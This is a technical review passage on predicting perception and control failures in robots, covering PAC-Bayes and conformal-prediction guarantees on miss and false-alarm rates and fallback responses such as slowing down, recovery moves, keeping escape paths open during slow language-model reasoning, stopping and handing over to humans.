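A predictor can have a low total error and still miss every failure. Farid and colleagues give an example in which a run fails if a visible quantity plus hidden noise exceeds a limit, which happens 12.5% of the time. The predictor with the lowest total error never raises an alarm, so it is wrong only 12.5% of the time. They therefore derived a second bound, on a weighted sum of the miss rate and the false positive rate. Engineers can change the weights to favour fewer misses or fewer false alarms. Putting all the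 weight on one rate gives a separate bound for that rate.

The team tested the method on a small drone that had to avoid obstacles. The predictor received 20 depth images a second and the drone needs about half a second to stop, so the alarm had to come at least ten images before a collision. Some courses had randomly placed obstacles, while others also had obstacles hidden behind the first ones. When an alarm stopped the real drone, the team repeated the flight without the predictor to see whether the drone would have crashed.

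In the second experiment, a robot arm with a camera on its wrist picked up mugs, using three control policies of different quality. A run failed if the arm pressed too hard on a mug or did not lift one. Training used 5,000 simulated environments in each stage.

| Test | Runs that fail, simulation | Bound on total error | Error in simulation | Error on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, random obstacles | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 (6.7%) |
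| Drone, hidden obstacles | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 (13.3%) |
| Arm, best policy | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 of 30 (6.7%) |
| Arm, middle policy | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 of 30 (13.3%) |
| Arm, worst policy | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% | 4 of 30 (13.3%) |

In simulation, every error rate was below its bound and within about three percentage points of it. The separate bounds for misses and false alarms were also close to the measured rates. The improvement over never raising an alarm varied. For the best arm policy, never raising an alarm would be wrong 12.4% of the time, not far above the bound of 8.7%.

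The real-robot tests were too small to check the bounds closely. The middle arm policy slightly exceeded its bound, but one fewer error would have put it well below. The drone's predictor caught all 11 failures and gave three false alarms in 19 safe flights. Catching all 11 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 24%. Software generated the drone's depth images from obstacle positions measured by a motion-capture system, so the flights did not test the predictor on noisy sensor data.

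The guarantee assumes that new environments come from the same distribution as the training ones. The training environments were simulated, so the guarantee covers the real room only if the simulation matches it. Farid and colleagues suggest extending the method to unfamiliar environments in future work.

They also say that meaningful guarantees are hard to get for a policy that succeeds 99.9% of the time. The bound on misses includes a term that shrinks as the number of failures in the training data grows. With 10,000 runs, ten failures and δ at 1%, this term alone exceeds 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing. Reducing it to five percentage points would take about 5,900 failures, which would require about 5.9 million runs.

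### Capping the miss rate with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction needs far fewer failures. It leaves the predictor unchanged and only sets the threshold, by ranking a new case's score among the scores of held-out cases.

Suppose engineers have failure scores from 19 past failures that they did not use for training, and they set the alarm threshold at the lowest score. If the next failure is like the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The alarm misses it only if its score is the lowest, which has a 1 in 20, or 5%, chance of happening. With 99 past failures, they could reduce false alarms by raising the threshold from the lowest score to the fifth-lowest, and the miss rate would still be 5%.

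Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, applied this method to robot warning systems. The method needs at least 1/ε − 1 past failures to guarantee a miss rate of ε. With fewer, it can keep its guarantee only by raising an alarm almost every time. They recommend about 30 failures for a miss rate of 5%. By their formula, a conventional guarantee at 95% confidence would need about 600. The difference is smaller if a threshold fixed in advance catches every new failure, because catching 59 out of 59 is enough to show a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence.

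Luo and colleagues tested the method on two sets of recorded driving data. A model predicted the paths of nearby road users, and the system had to warn the driver when one was about to come too close. They used about 50 to 70 unsafe examples to set the threshold, and the miss rate stayed within the guaranteed limit. On the nuScenes data, recorded in Boston and Singapore, the false positive rate was well below 1%. In simulated grasping, a 5% limit on misses gave a false positive rate of 11%, and a 10% limit gave 4%.

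They then replaced the grasping score with random numbers. The miss rate stayed within the limit, but the false positive rate was between 90% and 95%. A system that raises the alarm at random 95% of the time will catch about 95% of failures, so the guarantee doesn't measure how good the predictor is. Zhong and colleagues treat the miss rate as the main safety statistic but also report how often the robot uses a fallback, since a robot that is safe only because it keeps stopping isn't useful.

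The guaranteed miss rate is an average over all the sets of past failures that the engineers might have collected, so when they have only a few failures, the true miss rate can be well above it. With 19 failures and the lowest score as the threshold, there is a 38% chance that the true miss rate is above 5%, and a 14% chance that it is above 10%. With 99 failures and the fifth-lowest score, the chance of a miss rate above 10% is only about 2.5%. Farid and colleagues raise this objection and give an example in which many thresholds set by conformal prediction lead to a higher miss rate than promised. A PAC-Bayes bound instead holds with high probability for the particular training set.

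The guarantee is also an average over conditions. If 80% of failures happen in dry weather and 20% in rain, a system that misses 2% of the dry-weather failures and 17% of the rain failures still has an overall miss rate of 5%. Luo and colleagues leave guarantees for specific conditions to future work. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) adjusts the conformal score to the context, because errors depend heavily on conditions such as clutter and hidden objects.

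Misses may also come in groups. Luo and colleagues argue that this matters little to a driver, who rarely faces more than one collision, but more to a company with a large fleet. The miss rate varied little between random splits of their driving data, so they concluded that misses were not strongly correlated. But they used only one path from each scene, which removed the similar, neighbouring cases where correlated misses would be most likely.

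### Newer uses in navigation

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) trains a quadcopter's warning system on 25 unsafe flights. The system compares the current state with the closest known examples. It uses all 25 flights both to build the classifier and to set the threshold, so the lowest miss rate it can guarantee is 1/26, or 3.8%. A random forest had to set aside ten flights for the threshold, so the lowest miss rate it could guarantee was 1/11, or 9.1%. Adding safe flights to the data reduced false alarms without weakening the guarantee.

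Other systems use conformal prediction to set safety margins. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026) plans routes for a robot that balances on a ball. It measures how far moving obstacles strayed from their predicted positions in recorded data, then keeps the robot outside a circle around each predicted position, large enough to cover the next prediction error with a chosen probability. This probability applies to each future time step separately. Covering 20 steps together with 95% probability requires 99.75% at each step, which means larger circles and at least 399 recorded paths instead of 19.

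*CPNav* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a robot that searches unfamiliar buildings for an object. A vision-language model scores the possible actions, and conformal prediction uses the scores to select a set of plausible actions, which guides the robot. Earlier methods for deciding when to stop exploring gave no statistical guarantee for the robot's actions. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) calibrates obstacle detection. It describes a guarantee that depends on the particular calibration set, which addresses part of Farid and colleagues' objection.

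### Capping false alarms instead

Engineers set the thresholds for many recent monitors from successful runs, which are much easier to collect than failures. If they set the threshold at the highest score from 19 successful runs, the next successful run has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it. This limits false alarms but puts no limit on missed failures, because the calculation uses no data from failures.

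FIPER, the monitor that raises an alarm only when observations are unfamiliar and actions are uncertain, uses this approach. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* describes a single threshold based on each run's maximum score as simple but conservative. If scores normally rise when the robot turns a corner, for example, the threshold must be above those peaks, so it may miss an unusually high score on a straight stretch.

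*SAFE* (2025) and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) use a threshold that changes during the run, based on the usual score at each time step plus a margin. This suits an arm that repeats the same task, but it may suit a navigating robot less well, because 30 seconds into a trip one robot may be in a lift and another in a corridor.

The limit applies to whole runs, so it is much stricter than Kuhn's rate for single moments. With hour-long runs, a 5% limit allows false alarms in at most one failure-free hour in 20. A weak predictor would have to miss most failures to meet this limit.

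With 20 successful runs and a 10% limit on false positives, the correct threshold is the 19th-lowest of the runs' maximum scores. Using the 18th, which is the ordinary 90th percentile, gives an expected false positive rate of about 14%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses an uncorrected percentile of this kind and therefore calls its error level approximate.

### When deployment differs from calibration

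All of these conformal thresholds assume exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the new case and the calibration cases is equally likely. This is weaker than full independence, but it still rules out calibrating on summer days and driving on winter nights. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* lists correlated measurements, changing surroundings, different operators, worn hardware and drifting sensors as common violations. Users cannot tell from the threshold alone that its guarantee no longer holds.

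One exception is a change in how often failures happen. If failures become rarer but otherwise look the same, a threshold set only from failures keeps the same miss rate, but its precision falls.

The most direct solution is to recalibrate. Luo and colleagues consider this practical because they need only about 50 unsafe examples. That is reasonable for near-misses in traffic, but 50 collisions would be a lot for a delivery robot, and the old threshold would stay in use while engineers collected them.

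Another option is to filter out unfamiliar input before relying on the guarantee. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) tests predictions of human movement with and without such a filter. Every version met the target of fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours except one that replaced the conformal margins with values from an assumed bell curve. This suggests that the conformal margins mattered more than the filter, but the test used recorded movements from a standard data set, where unfamiliar input may have been rare.

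A third approach updates the threshold while the robot is moving. *CoCoNav* (2026) does this for a robot in a crowd, because a fixed calibration cannot follow changing prediction errors. In its simplest form, the update for a safety margin *r* is

rₜ₊₁ = rₜ + γ(eₜ − α)

Here eₜ is 1 if a person ended up outside the predicted area and 0 otherwise, α is the target error rate, and γ sets the step size. With α at 5% and γ at 0.2 metres, each error widens the margin by 19 centimetres and each correct prediction narrows it by 1 centimetre. *CoCoNav* adds a term that responds to accumulated errors. Its guarantee applies to the long-run average error rate, so the robot could still make many errors in one minute if a long period with few errors offset them.

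Failure alarms are harder to update online than predictions of pedestrian motion. A robot can see where a pedestrian went a second later, but if it stops after an alarm, it never finds out whether it would have failed. Farid and colleagues could check by repeating the drone's flight without the failure predictor, but a car on a public road can't recreate the same traffic.

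## What the robot does after a warning

An alarm prevents a failure only if the robot has a safe response to it. The table lists the fallbacks from mildest to strongest. Each one depends on something that may be missing when perception is unreliable.

| Fallback | What it needs to be safe |
|---|---|
| Trust the doubtful sensor less | A second sensor that still works |
| Slow down | No fast traffic close behind |
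| Make a recovery move | Free space, and a way to measure the robot's own motion |
| Replan | Another route or destination within reach |
| Stop | A place where standing still is safe |
| Hand over to a human | Time, and a person who is available |

A mild fallback is worth using at a lower probability of failure than a strong one. In the earlier example, where a missed failure delayed the delivery robot by 60 minutes, stopping was worthwhile above 1.6%. If slowing down adds five seconds but prevents only half of the failures, it is worthwhile above about 0.3%. A robot can therefore have several thresholds, and slow down at a score that would not justify stopping.

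### Trusting a sensor less

Many self-driving cars combine cameras with lidar. Low sun can blind the camera while the lidar still works, but software that combines their data with fixed weights gives the camera as much influence as before. *GEM*, a paper on detecting objects in glare and darkness, warns that fixed weights can have severe consequences when one sensor degrades or fails.

Kuhn adjusted the weights with failure predictors:

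1. Train a separate object detector for each sensor.
2. Record how well each detector does on each input.
3. Use these results to train a failure predictor for each sensor.
4. Train a combined detector that weights each sensor by its predicted chance of success.

Weighting each sensor by its chance of being right improved a leading camera-and-lidar detector by 4.6% on recorded drives. As a simplified example, suppose the camera places a car 20 metres away with a 0.2 chance of being right, and the lidar places it 12 metres away with a 0.9 chance. Equal weights give 16 metres, while weighting by the chance of being right gives (0.2 × 20 + 0.9 × 12)/1.1, or about 13.5 metres.

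Weighting doesn't help when both sensors fail at once. Chances of 0.2 and 0.3 produce the same 40/60 split as chances of 0.6 and 0.9, although only the second pair is good enough to drive on. The robot should therefore also check the chances themselves, and use a stronger fallback if both are low.

Another mild response is to check part of the image again. In a separate test on 4,000 street images, Kuhn used predicted segmentation errors to find regions where the software might have mislabelled a road user, then classified those regions again with a second network. Of these 4,686 regions, 78% contained a road user, and the second network classified the type of road user correctly in 64% of those. It was right for 99% of the cars but only 34% of the bicycles.

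Relabelling the pixels improved accuracy by at least 10 percentage points for 232 road users and reduced it by at least 10 points for 68. Average accuracy over all classes fell from 78.8% to 78.7% because the corrections also changed some background pixels. That loss may be acceptable if relabelling reveals a pedestrian the first network missed, but relabelling also marks some cyclists where there are none.

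### Slowing down

A robot moving at speed *v*, with reaction time *t* and braking deceleration *a*, needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/2a

to stop. At 1.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, the delivery robot needs 1.5 metres. At half the speed it needs only 0.56 metres. Slowing down also gives its sensors more readings per metre, and it is what Richter and Roy's car did in unfamiliar hallways.

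However, slowing down doesn't correct a perception error. If the cameras never detect the glass door, a robot that halves its speed still hits it, though with a quarter of the energy. Slowing can also make perception worse. The forest drone estimated depth from the shift between frames, and at half the speed it would move only half as far between them. A car that brakes for no visible reason also risks being hit from behind.

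### Choosing a recovery move

The forest drone's first emergency moves were designed by hand. Saxena and colleagues trained a later version to choose among four moves: half a metre to the left or right, or a 45-degree turn to the left or right. Each move took five seconds, and the drone hovered before and after it. The turns were new, and they can take the sun out of the camera's view.

The team carried the drone through the forest, made one of the four moves at each of the 825 alarms, and recorded whether perception recovered. They could try only one move per failure, so they never learned whether the other three would have worked. They added several images from each move to the training data, 7,539 in total after removing near-duplicates.

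They then trained two classifiers to predict the move from the image, one using successful recoveries and the other using failed attempts. For a new image x, the drone chooses the move y with the highest ratio

p⁺(y|x) / p⁻(y|x)

where p⁺ comes from the first classifier and p⁻ from the second. If left turns make up 40% of the recoveries on similar images but only 20% of the failed attempts, their ratio is 2. Dividing the two probabilities cancels out how often the team tried each move, because extra attempts raise both.

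| Test | Recovered, learned choice | Recovered, random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Carried by hand, over 3 km | 69% | 45% |
| In flight, over 6 km | 66% | 43% |

When a move failed, the drone tried another. A pilot took over after three failures in a row, or if the drone came dangerously close to an obstacle. If each attempt were independent, all three would fail about 4% of the time when the drone used the learned method to choose moves, and 19% when it chose at random. Both figures are probably too low, because the same glare may cause several moves to fail.

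The random moves, a control that Daftry and colleagues' tests lacked, show that the choice of move matters. But the team did not test a drone that hovered for five seconds, so some recoveries might have happened without any move. The team also seems to have counted a recovery when the failure predictor's score improved, without separately checking the depth map. A turn towards a scene that the predictor wrongly rates as safe would then count as a recovery.

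With the learned choice, the drone flew more than 1,200 metres on average between pilot interventions, compared with 1,000 metres for the original predictor, but the difference could easily be chance. If all 6 kilometres used the learned choice, there were about five interventions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 500 metres to 3.7 kilometres for the true average. The recovery rates are better evidence because alarms were much more common than interventions.

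These moves need free space that the forward camera may not show. A turn on the spot needs less room than a sideways move, but it doesn't provide the change of viewpoint that depth estimation requires. The drone also has to measure its own motion while its main camera is unreliable, and it did this with a second, downward-facing camera.

In his thesis, Saxena also tested pre-emptive moves, which the drone makes even when the current image is reliable if it predicts that they will improve its performance. A drone can also respond after a failure. Robohub describes a vision-based quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) from the University of Zurich that recovered after people threw it into the air to imitate a failure during aggressive flight. It did this several hundred times, indoors and outdoors. A drone that loses control close to the ground may not have enough height to recover.

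### Keeping an escape path open

A stronger response to a warning is to replan. The route planners described earlier avoid places where perception is likely to fail, but a robot already in motion may have to change its destination quickly. If a car at 30 metres per second takes three seconds to decide whether to leave the motorway, it travels 90 metres and may miss the exit.

Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, designed a controller that keeps its options open while a slow language model chooses between them. It works as follows:

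1. Before the robot is in use, a small language model converts descriptions of ordinary scenes into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The software stores these lists.
2. During operation, an object detector lists what the camera shows, and the small model converts this list too. If the result is too different from the stored scenes, the software raises an alarm.
3. A larger language model receives the description. It chooses whether the robot should continue or go to one of several safe destinations.
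4. Until the answer arrives, the robot follows a path from which it can still reach every destination on offer.

To make the last step possible, the controller constantly plans a normal path and a recovery path to each available destination. Let uⁱ(t) be the command at time t on the recovery path to destination i, and K the longest time the larger model should take to answer. The controller requires

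uⁱ(t) = uʲ(t) for all destinations i and j, from t = 0 to K.

The recovery paths are therefore identical for the first K seconds and then branch. They also share their first command with the normal path, so the drone can switch to them at any step. After an alarm, the drone usually descends and slows down, because this keeps all the branches within reach.

Sinha and colleagues prove that the robot reaches the chosen destination within a fixed time. The proof assumes that the robot starts with at least one escape path, that its model of its own motion is correct, and that the answer arrives within K seconds.

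One study compared three planners in 500 simulated quadrotor flights. A dangerous anomaly appeared between one and four seconds into each flight, and the planners allowed a language model up to 1.5 seconds to answer.

| Planner | Flights that reached the chosen destination |
|---|---|
| Looks for an escape path only after the answer | 15% |
| Keeps escape paths but ignores the delay | 23% |
| Keeps escape paths open during the delay | 100% |

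The 100% follows from the design, because the simulation met the assumptions of the proof. The test also puts the middle planner at a disadvantage. In Sinha and colleagues' example, that planner could still have reached other landing sites when the language model's answer arrived, but the model had chosen one that was now out of reach. Choosing again from the sites still within reach might have avoided the crash.

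The delays on real hardware were longer than in the simulation:

| Component | Average time |
|---|---|
| Path planner | 0.02 s |
| Object detector | 0.03 s |
| Small language model | 0.03 s |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, reasoning step by step | 3.1 s |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 18.9 s |

For the flight tests, the team used GPT-3.5 Turbo and set K to 4.3 seconds, which was long enough for 95% of 500 trial queries, so about one answer in 20 would come too late for the guarantee to hold. None came late during the flights. The team left an automatic response to late answers for future work.

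GPT-3.5 Turbo was faster than GPT-4 but less accurate. In a written test about a simulated air taxi, GPT-4 selected a fallback in 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones, compared with 82% and 28% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Newer models probably do better, but a robot that waits longer for a better answer must still keep its escape paths open for longer.

The real quadrotor had to land on a red box in a cluttered area. When another drone was already on the box, it diverted to a blue one, and when both boxes were occupied, it flew to a holding zone. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground also triggered the alarm. The quadrotor slowed down, the language model judged the keyboard harmless, and the landing went ahead. These flights show that the parts work together, but Sinha and colleagues don't report how many flights they ran, so the success rate can't be estimated.

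### Stopping

Stopping is a good fallback for a wheeled robot on level ground when perception has failed completely, because its brakes hold it in place even if it does not know where it is. Exceptions include a robot in a lift doorway or on a tram line, and one that balances on a ball and has to keep moving to stay upright.

A drone that stops moving forward must still stay in the air. Without a good velocity estimate, it can use its inertial sensors to stay roughly level, but a tilt error of one degree accelerates it sideways at about 0.17 metres per second squared. Ignoring air resistance, after ten seconds it would be moving at 1.7 metres per second and have drifted almost 9 metres. Landing solves the problem only if the ground is clear and the drone can control its sideways speed, which Ingenuity could not do on its last flights.

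A car can stop and stay still, but it may be in a bad place to do so. At 30 metres per second, gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared takes ten seconds and 150 metres, and the car has to steer correctly throughout. If it stops in its lane, the traffic behind must react in time. Pulling onto the hard shoulder is safer, but the car must first find the shoulder and check that it is empty, using the same perception system that was predicted to fail.

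### Handing over to a human

A human can resolve situations that no automatic fallback covers, but takes time to respond. The driver studies showed that people often need several seconds to take over a car and longer to steady it. The car must drive safely in the meantime, and it needs another fallback in case the driver never responds. A delivery robot can instead stop and wait for help.

Remote operators can also handle only a limited number of calls. If each of 100 robots calls for help once an hour and a call takes five minutes, more than eight operators are busy at any time, on average. Fewer alarms would save money, but Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026, *Physical AI*) caution that withholding necessary help can make a robot less safe or leave its task unfinished.

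### An ordered list of fallbacks

Zhong and colleagues combine several fallbacks in a fixed order. Their robot first checks each proposed action against fixed rules, including whether it could still brake safely afterwards. If every action fails the checks, the robot works through this list:

1. Stop, using a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance.
2. Back up to the last position where an acceptable action existed.
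3. Replan, with more candidate actions and a shorter planning horizon.
4. Ask a human to take control remotely, and save the recording for later analysis.

The list starts with stopping because it should always be available. The paper says the robot tries each fallback until one "succeeds", which presumably means that the robot has an acceptable action again. If stopping itself counted as success, the robot would never try the other fallbacks.

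The team tested the system on a simulated robot arm, with 600 runs for each version.

| Version | Task success | Collision | Stuck | Human intervention | Fallback rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety checks | 54% | 18% | 12% | 21% | 0% |
| Fixed checks | 55% | 4% | 17% | 15% | 11% |
| Fixed checks and learned risk prediction | 62% | 3% | 9% | 12% | 8% |

The fixed checks prevented most collisions, but the arm got stuck more often and completed hardly any more tasks. Adding learned risk prediction barely changed the collision rate. It mainly helped the arm choose actions that made progress, so the arm got stuck about half as often and used fewer fallbacks. A failure predictor can therefore reduce the progress lost to needless stops as well as trigger necessary ones.

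Zhong and colleagues say that uses of each fallback should be counted separately, but their results combine all four into one rate. The 8% could be mostly brief stops or mostly calls to a human, which are very different burdens. Stopping is also easier for an arm on a fixed base than for a drone or a car.

### Failures after the fallback has started

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) tested fallbacks in a driving simulator. The car received faulty commands that could make it skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or use up its travel budget. A monitor simulated each command several steps ahead. If it predicted a problem, the car slowed down and followed its lane cautiously instead.

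The monitor raised mission success from 44% to 73% over 108 runs. Tsai and Hariri analysed the 30 remaining failures and found that the fallback had already started in all of them. The car violated a driving-safety limit in 24 of these runs, and 21 took place in dense traffic. Tsai and Hariri conclude that these failures mainly reflect weak recovery rather than weak detection.

That conclusion is a little too strong, because in nine of the 30 runs the monitor detected the mission problem late or not at all. The car also used the fallback more than five times per run on average, so it probably used it in many successful runs. The study does not report the share of successful runs in which the car used the fallback, which would show how strongly fallback use is linked to failure.

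The timing of the warning made a large difference:

| Monitor | Fallbacks per run | Mission success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44% |
| Checks only the present state | 30 | 44% |
| Predicts one step ahead | 17 | 52% |
| Predicts four steps ahead | 5 | 72% |

The number of alarms or fallbacks is a poor measure of how many failures a robot avoids. A monitor that looked only at the present state triggered many fallbacks but saved no more missions than having no monitor. ORCA, a collision-avoidance method that does not check the mission, triggered about 50 fallbacks per run, and only 40% of missions succeeded.

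Looking further ahead also caused more false alarms. In runs without faults, the four-step monitor rejected 8% of acceptable commands, compared with 1% for the one-step monitor. These figures are rough, because the published percentages suggest that Tsai and Hariri used only about six fault-free runs per setting.

### Faults that disable everything at once

Suppose that perception fails on 1% of trips, the predictor misses 10% of those failures, and the fallback fails on 10% of the trips where it is needed. If these failures are independent and an accident requires all three, accidents happen on one trip in 10,000. If glare also makes all three fail together on one trip in 1,000, accidents become about 11 times as common, and improving the predictor in ordinary conditions would hardly reduce them.

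In Sinha and colleagues' system, for example, the fast alarm and the slow language model both depend on the same list of detected objects, so neither can respond to an object missing from it. In a driving simulator, where the images looked unlike the object detector's training photographs, the alarm was at best 70% accurate. When the team corrected the list by hand, accuracy rose to 94%.

Escape paths also depend on the robot's position estimate, since a badly wrong estimate would make every path start from the wrong place. In the quadrotor tests, the estimate came from a motion-capture system, which tracks the drone with external cameras. The system had a blind spot above the blue box, and the drone made a small jump before landing there. Sinha and colleagues attribute the jump to both the blind spot and an upward push from air near the surface.

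The 2026 studies leave this problem mostly untested. Tsai and Hariri put faults into the car's commands but left its perception working, so the fallback still had accurate information about the road. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their safety checks can miss a transparent obstacle when the depth sensor does. Saxena and colleagues come closest to a realistic test, because their drone's forward camera really was unreliable and a separate camera measured its motion, though darkness could still disable both.

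The best protection is a last fallback that depends on as few other systems as possible. For example, a ground robot could have a bumper switch wired directly to brakes that close when the power fails. Engineers should also treat a missing failure score as a warning, because a crashed predictor raises no alarms.

The response to a missing score should still be proportionate. When Zhong and colleagues ran their risk prediction on a nearby server, 0.4% of decisions took longer than the 300-millisecond limit. Their robot ignores a late prediction and relies on the fixed checks, which run on board in 14 milliseconds. If it stopped each time instead, it would make a needless stop about every 40 seconds, at a typical 165 milliseconds per decision.
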